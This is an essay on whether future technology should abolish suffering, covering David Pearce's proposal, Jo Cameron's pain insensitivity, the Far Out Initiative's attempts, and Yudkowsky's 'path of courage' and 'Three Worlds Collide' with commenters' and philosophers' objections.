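In Alexander's illustration of Pearce's plan, human feelings now run from −50 (tortured despair) to +50 (ecstasy), and Pearce would shift the range to run from +50 to +150. This resembles adding a trillion to every utility, except that feelings have a real zero point, below which they are unpleasant. The shift would therefore leave people's choices unchanged but change what their lives are like. Someone who touched a hot stove might drop from +120 to +60 and pull their hand away to get back up. Pearce expects people to keep adapting, but around a higher level, and they could still prefer Mozart to Morrissey.

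In everyday life, people can care about something without suffering over it. One of Yudkowsky's commenters might dislike the color of a room and want to change it, but would not suffer from living there. A hot stove is more urgent, however, and a person enjoying +60 might not bother to move away from it.

Renstrom makes a similar objection to Pearce's more modest suggestion of selecting for low pain sensitivity. People already ignore minor aches, and if all pain were that faint, they might ignore signs of serious illness too. She also quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins, who wonders why animals don't have a painless "little red flag" in the brain that stops them from repeating a mistake. His answer is that animals have competing desires and might overrule the flag, so natural selection would favor flags only if animals never overruled them. Severe pain is hard to overrule. Cameron's burns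 and her severe but painless hip degeneration are what we would expect if this objection is right.

Dawkins explains why evolution produced pain, but he doesn't show that nothing else could work. He says natural selection wouldn't favor a painless system just because it is less unpleasant. Engineers would have a reason to prefer one, and they could try to build a painless alarm that nobody can ignore. One commenter thinks the worst thing about pain is that it is "pushy" and would happily remove that, but on Dawkins's account the pushiness is what needs to be kept. The plan depends on whether a signal can be impossible to ignore without being unpleasant. Cameron's case can't settle this, because her alarm often fails to go off. Another commenter's compromise would avoid the problem by letting a burned finger hurt for minutes or hours instead of days.

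### Attempts so far

Nobody can yet give an adult Cameron's condition. Several companies have developed drugs that block FAAH, but according to Mikaeili and colleagues, none has reached the clinic. A 2016 trial of one such drug killed a participant and put five others in the hospital, probably because that drug also acted on other targets. *New psychiatric treatments to boost brain bliss molecule not yet delivering* (June 2026), from the Australian institute NeuRA, announced a review of FAAH drugs for psychiatric disorders. One of the researchers expects that raising anandamide might help some patients but is unlikely to be a universal solution.

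The Far Out Initiative, a company that Joshua Michael Sparks founded in 2023 in conversation with Pearce, had hoped to reproduce Cameron's biology more directly. It planned to edit farm animals' genes to reduce their suffering, and to silence FAAH temporarily in people with small rings of DNA at a clinic on a Caribbean island. In April 2024 it paused its work on the rings because delivery problems would probably have kept them from working as intended, and it began considering other ways to edit people's genes.

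The Far Out Initiative announced in *An Update* (3 May 2026) that it had abandoned the whole program. It cited the delivery problem, the UK Biobank analysis, and a Pfizer drug that raised anandamide about tenfold without relieving arthritis pain. The company also argued that changing an adult's chemistry could not have the same effect as in Cameron, whose brain had developed under altered chemistry since before she was born. That is plausible and fits the Pfizer result, but the drug could also have failed because anandamide is not the main reason Cameron feels so little pain.

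The Far Out Initiative now wants to use focused ultrasound on four brain circuits that it associates with defeat, lasting anxiety, the unpleasantness of pain, and ecstatic states. In *Valence Engineering*, the company asks for $100,000 to pay for the founder's work, legal costs and recruiting a scientific team, and it admits that its list of circuits may be partly wrong. It wants to keep people's responses to real threats and reduce only alarm that never stops. This aim is closer to the path of courage than to Pearce's painless world, but the company still bases its case on what it calls a "single empirical fact", the life of Jo Cameron.

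## Should a future that can abolish suffering do so?

Even if engineers built a painless alarm that nobody could ignore, Yudkowsky would hesitate to replace pain with it, because he fears that human nature might collapse into something much simpler if people delete large parts of it.

### The case for the path of courage

Pain may be one of those parts because it does more than prevent injuries. One commenter on *Serious Stories* argued that the brain circuits behind tears also let people sympathize when others cry. Another wanted to keep some of those circuits to go on understanding old memories from the inside. The same commenter hoped to become strong enough that pain could never fill the whole mind, which is close to what Yudkowsky means by strengthening people.

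The same commenter suggested that suffering might be removed without loss if pleasures were at least as varied as the things people can see, and if the brain never reduced them to a single signal for "good". The commenter wasn't sure this made sense, but it helps explain the fear of collapse. If one quantity guides everything you do, you have a reason to drop your friends when something else produces more of it. Separate motives protect you from this, and pain supplies several of them.

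Two commenters also give reasons for caution. One expects bigger changes to the mind to carry more risk, because evolution has adjusted the mind's parts to each other over a long time. Another thinks it is dangerous to be able to change the rules of the game, or to change how your brain perceives the game. People who gained both powers at about the same time would judge the results of their changes with minds they had just altered.

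But the path of courage also changes minds, since it makes them harder to break. A commenter defends part of this change by noting that some people don't develop post-traumatic stress disorder after trauma, so resistance to it is already within the human range. This is a good argument, but it also supports Pearce, because Jo Cameron is human too and seems to have suffered very little. If staying within the human range makes a change safe, changes well beyond the path of courage may also be safe.

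### Pearce's case

Pearce argues that pain and low moods evolved because they helped our ancestors' genes spread. That gives us no reason to think they are good for the people who feel them. He considers abolishing suffering morally urgent and responds to several objections.

One objection is that life without suffering would be shallow. According to *David Pearce*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Pearce distinguishes his gradients from "indiscriminate maxed-out bliss" and says they are compatible with many different values and "intentional objects", meaning the things that feelings are about. A mathematician could still care about proofs and a father about his children, and both would feel better or worse depending on how things went. This is a good answer to the fear that everyone would want the same thing, but it is less convincing about grief. Someone whose mood falls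 from +120 to +60 when a friend dies has noticed the loss, but many people would say that feeling fairly good at the funeral is the wrong response.

Pearce suspects that such reactions will look quaint one day. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* reports that doctors used to defend the pain of childbirth. Charles Meigs, a nineteenth-century professor of obstetrics, called it "most desirable", and in 1847 a New York medical journal printed the view that surgery requires pain. These examples should make anyone less confident that emotional pain is indispensable, but they don't prove that it isn't, because an anesthetic wears off after a few hours and leaves the patient still able to feel pain.

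The objection that a painless world would have no stories is weaker, since people who felt only varying degrees of bliss could still try to do something and fail. One commenter also expected such people to get everything we get from Shakespeare's tragedies, and more intensely, just by listening to music.

In an interview with Sentience Research, Pearce answers critics who call genetic changes reckless by saying that "all children born today are untested genetic experiments". Parents already gamble with their children's genes, and the children all age and die and are prone to distress. He concludes that people who want children should at least "experiment more responsibly". He is right that ordinary reproduction isn't safe, but it shuffles genes that have mostly worked in earlier generations. A mistake there usually harms one family, while a mistake in a new system of motivation could harm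 everyone who adopted it.

The urgency of abolishing suffering depends partly on how bad suffering is compared to how good happiness is. One commenter was 50 percent sure that great suffering and great happiness matter equally, and 50 percent sure that suffering matters about 100 times as much. If you measure in units of happiness, the weight of suffering is 1 or 100, which averages 50.5. If you measure in units of suffering, the weight of happiness is 1 or 0.01, which averages 0.505, so suffering matters only about 1.98 times as much. Both calculations use the same beliefs, and the commenter didn't know which answer to act on. Anyone unsure how to compare pain and pleasure should therefore be wary of precise claims about the urgency of abolition.

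### A child from a painless world

Yudkowsky imagined a child who grew up with less pain than we have and wanted to remove more. A commenter called Pablo asked instead whether a child who grew up in a world with no pain should try to create the kinds that Yudkowsky would keep in ours. It is hard to say that she should, and if she shouldn't, it is hard to see why we should keep them. A later reader called this the best argument for ending suffering they had heard.

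The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had published a general form of this argument in 2006, called the reversal test. They applied it mainly to people who oppose making humans more intelligent. They ask anyone who thinks more intelligence would be bad whether less would be good. Someone who thinks both changes would be bad needs to explain why the present level is best. Otherwise, they may just be attached to the status quo.

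Yudkowsky had used similar reasoning against leaving the world as it is, since it would be surprising if the world contained exactly the right amount of pain. The test poses the same problem for the path of courage, because people who had removed the pain that destroys minds would still have to explain why the remaining amount was right.

Bostrom and Ord's second version is for people who say they simply dislike disruption. Adapted to pain, it might begin with a pollutant that is about to make everyone more sensitive to pain. Doctors cancel its effect with a permanent treatment. Years later the pollutant disappears, so the treatment will leave people less sensitive than they were originally. Should anyone put something in the water to restore their original sensitivity? Pain will change unless someone acts, so dislike of disruption can't be the whole reason for saying yes.

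Some reasons for keeping things as they are do pass these tests, and Bostrom and Ord accept that the risks and burdens of a transition can be among them. A commenter replying to Pablo shares his suspicion of status quo bias but adds that bigger departures from what evolution produced are more dangerous. This would explain why we should hesitate to remove pain and why the child should hesitate to add it. But it doesn't make pain valuable, and this reason for keeping it would no longer apply if removing it became safe.

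Another commenter wasn't sure why they should care what the child wants. People who start from different conditions may end up with very different values, so a future that one of them loves might be worthless to another. On this view, we can keep heartbreak because we, as we are now, care about lives that include it. The view is consistent, but it only justifies keeping heartbreak for people who still value it after thinking about it. It also gives them little authority over their grandchildren, who will have started from different conditions.

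The child could be missing something without knowing it, as a person born deaf might be missing music. One commenter, writing as a visitor from a far more advanced world, said that a broken heart sounded like "an interesting experience" and ordered one, along with a defeat in a fist fight. Perhaps the child would want to try them too, but ordering one heartbreak and then going home is very different from having to live with the risk of it.

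### Can the path of courage stop?

Yudkowsky also worried that each generation would remove the worst pain left to it, until the path of courage led to Pearce's world anyway.

This would happen only if people kept wanting to remove the worst pain they knew, however mild it became. They might not, since few people would edit their brains to get rid of the pain of a stubbed toe, even if it were the worst pain left. A commenter pointed out that people already pay a lot of money to do painful things such as climbing Everest. Another replied that climbers want effort and adventure more than pain, and that most people don't climb mountains. Heartbreak is also much worse than a stubbed toe, so people might at least remove that too, which is further than Yudkowsky would like them to go.

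Attitudes to heartbreak may already be changing. Yudkowsky wondered if *Romeo and Juliet* would one day seem like a relic, and a commenter thought it now does to anyone who knows the details. Juliet is thirteen, she and Romeo know each other for less than a week, and he starts the play pining for another girl.

Another commenter asked what people on the path of courage would do about broken legs. They might choose not to prevent the next one because they think broken legs make their lives richer. They might complain about each broken leg but never think of preventing it. Or they might prevent as many as they can and trust that they will never succeed completely. The second option requires them to overlook an obvious solution, and the third leaves the amount of pain to luck. Only the first is a decision to stop preventing pain, and the people making it would need a reason.

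One possible reason to keep some pain is that it is useful, but how useful it is depends on technology. When Yudkowsky wanted to keep the pain that stops you from putting your finger in a fire, a commenter answered, "Just regenerate the finger." As medicine improves, pain becomes less useful as a warning, so less of it would be worth keeping for this reason.

A better line is between pain that does lasting damage to a mind and pain that people recover from. Observers could check whether someone has recovered, and their answer wouldn't depend on what they were used to. This makes sense of Yudkowsky's phrase about broken hearts without broken people. However, it only separates out the pain that must be removed, and gives no reason to keep the rest.

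The most promising reason to keep some pain is that it is part of caring. If you burned your friend's hand and felt nothing bad, you might not care much about your friend. If grief and guilt can't be separated from love, each generation would have the same reason to keep them, however mild its other pains became. But nobody knows whether they can be separated. Cameron loves her children and spends time helping people, although she suffers very little, so the connection may be looser than it seems. For now, this is a reason to be careful about removing grief and guilt, but not the pain of a burned finger.

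### "Three Worlds Collide"

Three weeks after the post, Yudkowsky (2009) explored the choice in a science fiction novella, *Three Worlds Collide*. A human spaceship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children, who are conscious and suffer. The Superhappies feel no pain, are far more powerful than humans, and are appalled that humans let their children suffer.

The Superhappies offer a compromise in which all three species change. The Babyeaters would stop eating children who can suffer. Humans would give up physical pain, embarrassment and other kinds of distress. The Superhappies would take up human art and humor. To make the deal fair to the Babyeaters, the Superhappies and humans would both start eating babies that aren't yet conscious.

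The story has two endings. In one, the Superhappies change humanity. In the other, the crew blow up the star of a human colony to cut the only route to the rest of humanity, and about 15 billion people die. Yudkowsky told readers that the second ending would count as the true one only if somebody suggested it in time, and readers did.

But several of them preferred the Superhappies' ending. One said the story had pushed them further toward it. Another, who had led a sheltered life and never had a broken heart, didn't feel anything was missing. A third wrote that the story hadn't made being modified seem bad enough to justify 15 billion deaths. But the same reader thought the Superhappies couldn't cut negative emotions out of a brain and leave everything else untouched, so the result would no longer be human.

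These reactions are weak evidence of whether people would choose abolition in real life. The Superhappies' offer comes with baby-eating and a threat of force, and the alternative is mass killing. Someone could reject the offer and accept Pearce's plan, or accept the offer only to save the 15 billion people. The storytelling also wasn't neutral. One reader noticed that the Superhappy ending got a single, fairly dull installment about how horrible everyone found the future, while the other ending got two, with more plot and character.

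The economist Robin Hanson (2009) objected more broadly that because people's moral beliefs are inconsistent, a good writer can shift them by choosing which dilemmas people read about and in what order. Hanson expected that Yudkowsky had chosen dilemmas to move readers toward Yudkowsky's own beliefs, and saw no reason to think those were better than other authors' beliefs. Hanson would rather read philosophers, whose arguments are explicit.

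Yudkowsky replied that he had published his explicit arguments first and had made the Superhappies' case as strong as he could. He also thought that fiction can give readers an experience, which abstract argument can't. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* made readers feel what it was like for an enslaved mother to lose her child, and he considered this a valid argument against slavery because sympathy is part of how humans decide what is right. He admitted that fiction can mislead, but thought abstract arguments were easier to abuse, because it is easier to assert that slavery is good for slaves than to write a believable story in which it is.

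Another reader answered that a novel about a girl who dies after working in a sweatshop would be just as moving, although whether to ban sweatshops is a much more complicated question. This is a serious problem for using stories to decide what to do about pain. A story can make you feel what heartbreak is like, which matters if you are about to abolish it, but it can't show how often heartbreak does any good. The novella's readers illustrate both sides of Hanson's worry. One came to agree with Yudkowsky more and took this as a sign of manipulation, while others came to side with the Superhappies.

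### Who would choose?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks similar questions about a future with advanced AI in *On green* (2024), which links to *Serious Stories* and refers to Yudkowsky's essays on utopia. "Green" is his name for an attitude that respects nature and tradition and enjoys things it doesn't control. He shares the common worry that AI will leave humans with too little power, but he also worries that it could leave them with too much, and asks, "What is love if you can design your lover?"

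Carlsmith values the independence of a lover you haven't designed, who can leave you. That independence doesn't require heartbreak. In Pearce's world, your lover could still surprise you, refuse you or leave, and you would feel worse than before but wouldn't suffer. Carlsmith's worry is therefore a stronger objection to a world where people control everything than to a world without pain.

Carlsmith also discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought we have some reason to keep valuable things just because they already exist. For example, Cohen thought there was some reason not to replace All Souls, his college at Oxford, even with a better college. We might have the same kind of reason to preserve human nature. But Cohen didn't extend this to bad things, so his view gives us a reason to keep love but not the suffering that comes with it, unless the two are inseparable. Carlsmith himself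 thinks we should often replace something when we can get something better, after accounting for the risks and downsides of the change. His best guess is that much of the value of the future lies in quite radical changes.

People may not all have to make the same choice. A commenter on *Serious Stories* expected that if individuals are free to decide, they won't all give up pain at the same time, so everyone else can watch what happens to those who go first. This is the most practical answer to the argument from risk, because others could see whether the early adopters still look after their children, notice injuries and finish difficult projects.

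Asking people who had given up pain whether they miss anything would be less useful. A reader of *On green* believes they are probably genetically unable to feel the effects of oxytocin, a hormone linked to affectionate love. The reader suspects that this feeling draws others to green, and considers green a mistake. Someone replied that other people might be noticing something real that this reader can't see. Both reactions are reasonable, and people who had given up pain could have the same argument with people who hadn't.

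Boredom is the clearest example of the problem. Yudkowsky considers it as indispensable as sympathy. One commenter, however, was open to deleting memories to enjoy the same experience again, and another quoted an old online chat in which someone said that if having no problems became a problem, people would quickly solve that too. But if you edited out your boredom and then did the same thing for a thousand years, you would have removed the feeling that would have made you stop, and you would truthfully say you were content. Early adopters should therefore start with changes they can undo, and undo them now and then to see what they think.

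Pearce's plan depends on parents choosing genes for children, who can't choose for themselves, but parents who leave pain in place are also choosing for their children. A reader of "Three Worlds Collide" suggested a compromise in which pain is off by default and people can turn it on if they decide it is worth having. This would respect both the children and the adults who value heartbreak. It might also change what heartbreak is like, because people would know they could end it.

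Recent work on life after AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what humans can, is mostly about the loss of things other than pain. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) fears that people who rely on AI will lose the ability to care. He treats care as a set of skills that people can cultivate and that make life worth living, and he wants designers to build AI that supports those skills. If he is right, people could lose much of what the path of courage tries to protect while still feeling plenty of pain.

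*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes a rule for automating jobs that would also apply to abolishing pain. Work gives people community, skills and meaning, but also causes stress and danger. Automation is an improvement only if it removes the harmful work and something better provides the benefits people got from it. The paper also sets minimum levels for separate parts of a good life, so that more entertainment can't automatically make up for the loss of irreplaceable relationships. By this standard, abolishing pain would be wrong if it damaged people's ability to love, however pleasant they found the result. The rule gives no reason to keep pain if people could lose it without that damage.

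Some future minds may not be human. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that people could carelessly create huge numbers of artificial minds that suffer. Pearce's goal covers every being that can feel, whereas Yudkowsky's sketch of the path of courage is about people. The best reasons for that path don't apply to a mind that doesn't exist yet, since it has no inherited nature to preserve and no attachment to heartbreak. Much like Pablo's child, its designers would be deciding whether to add suffering where there was none, and they would need a very good reason to do it.
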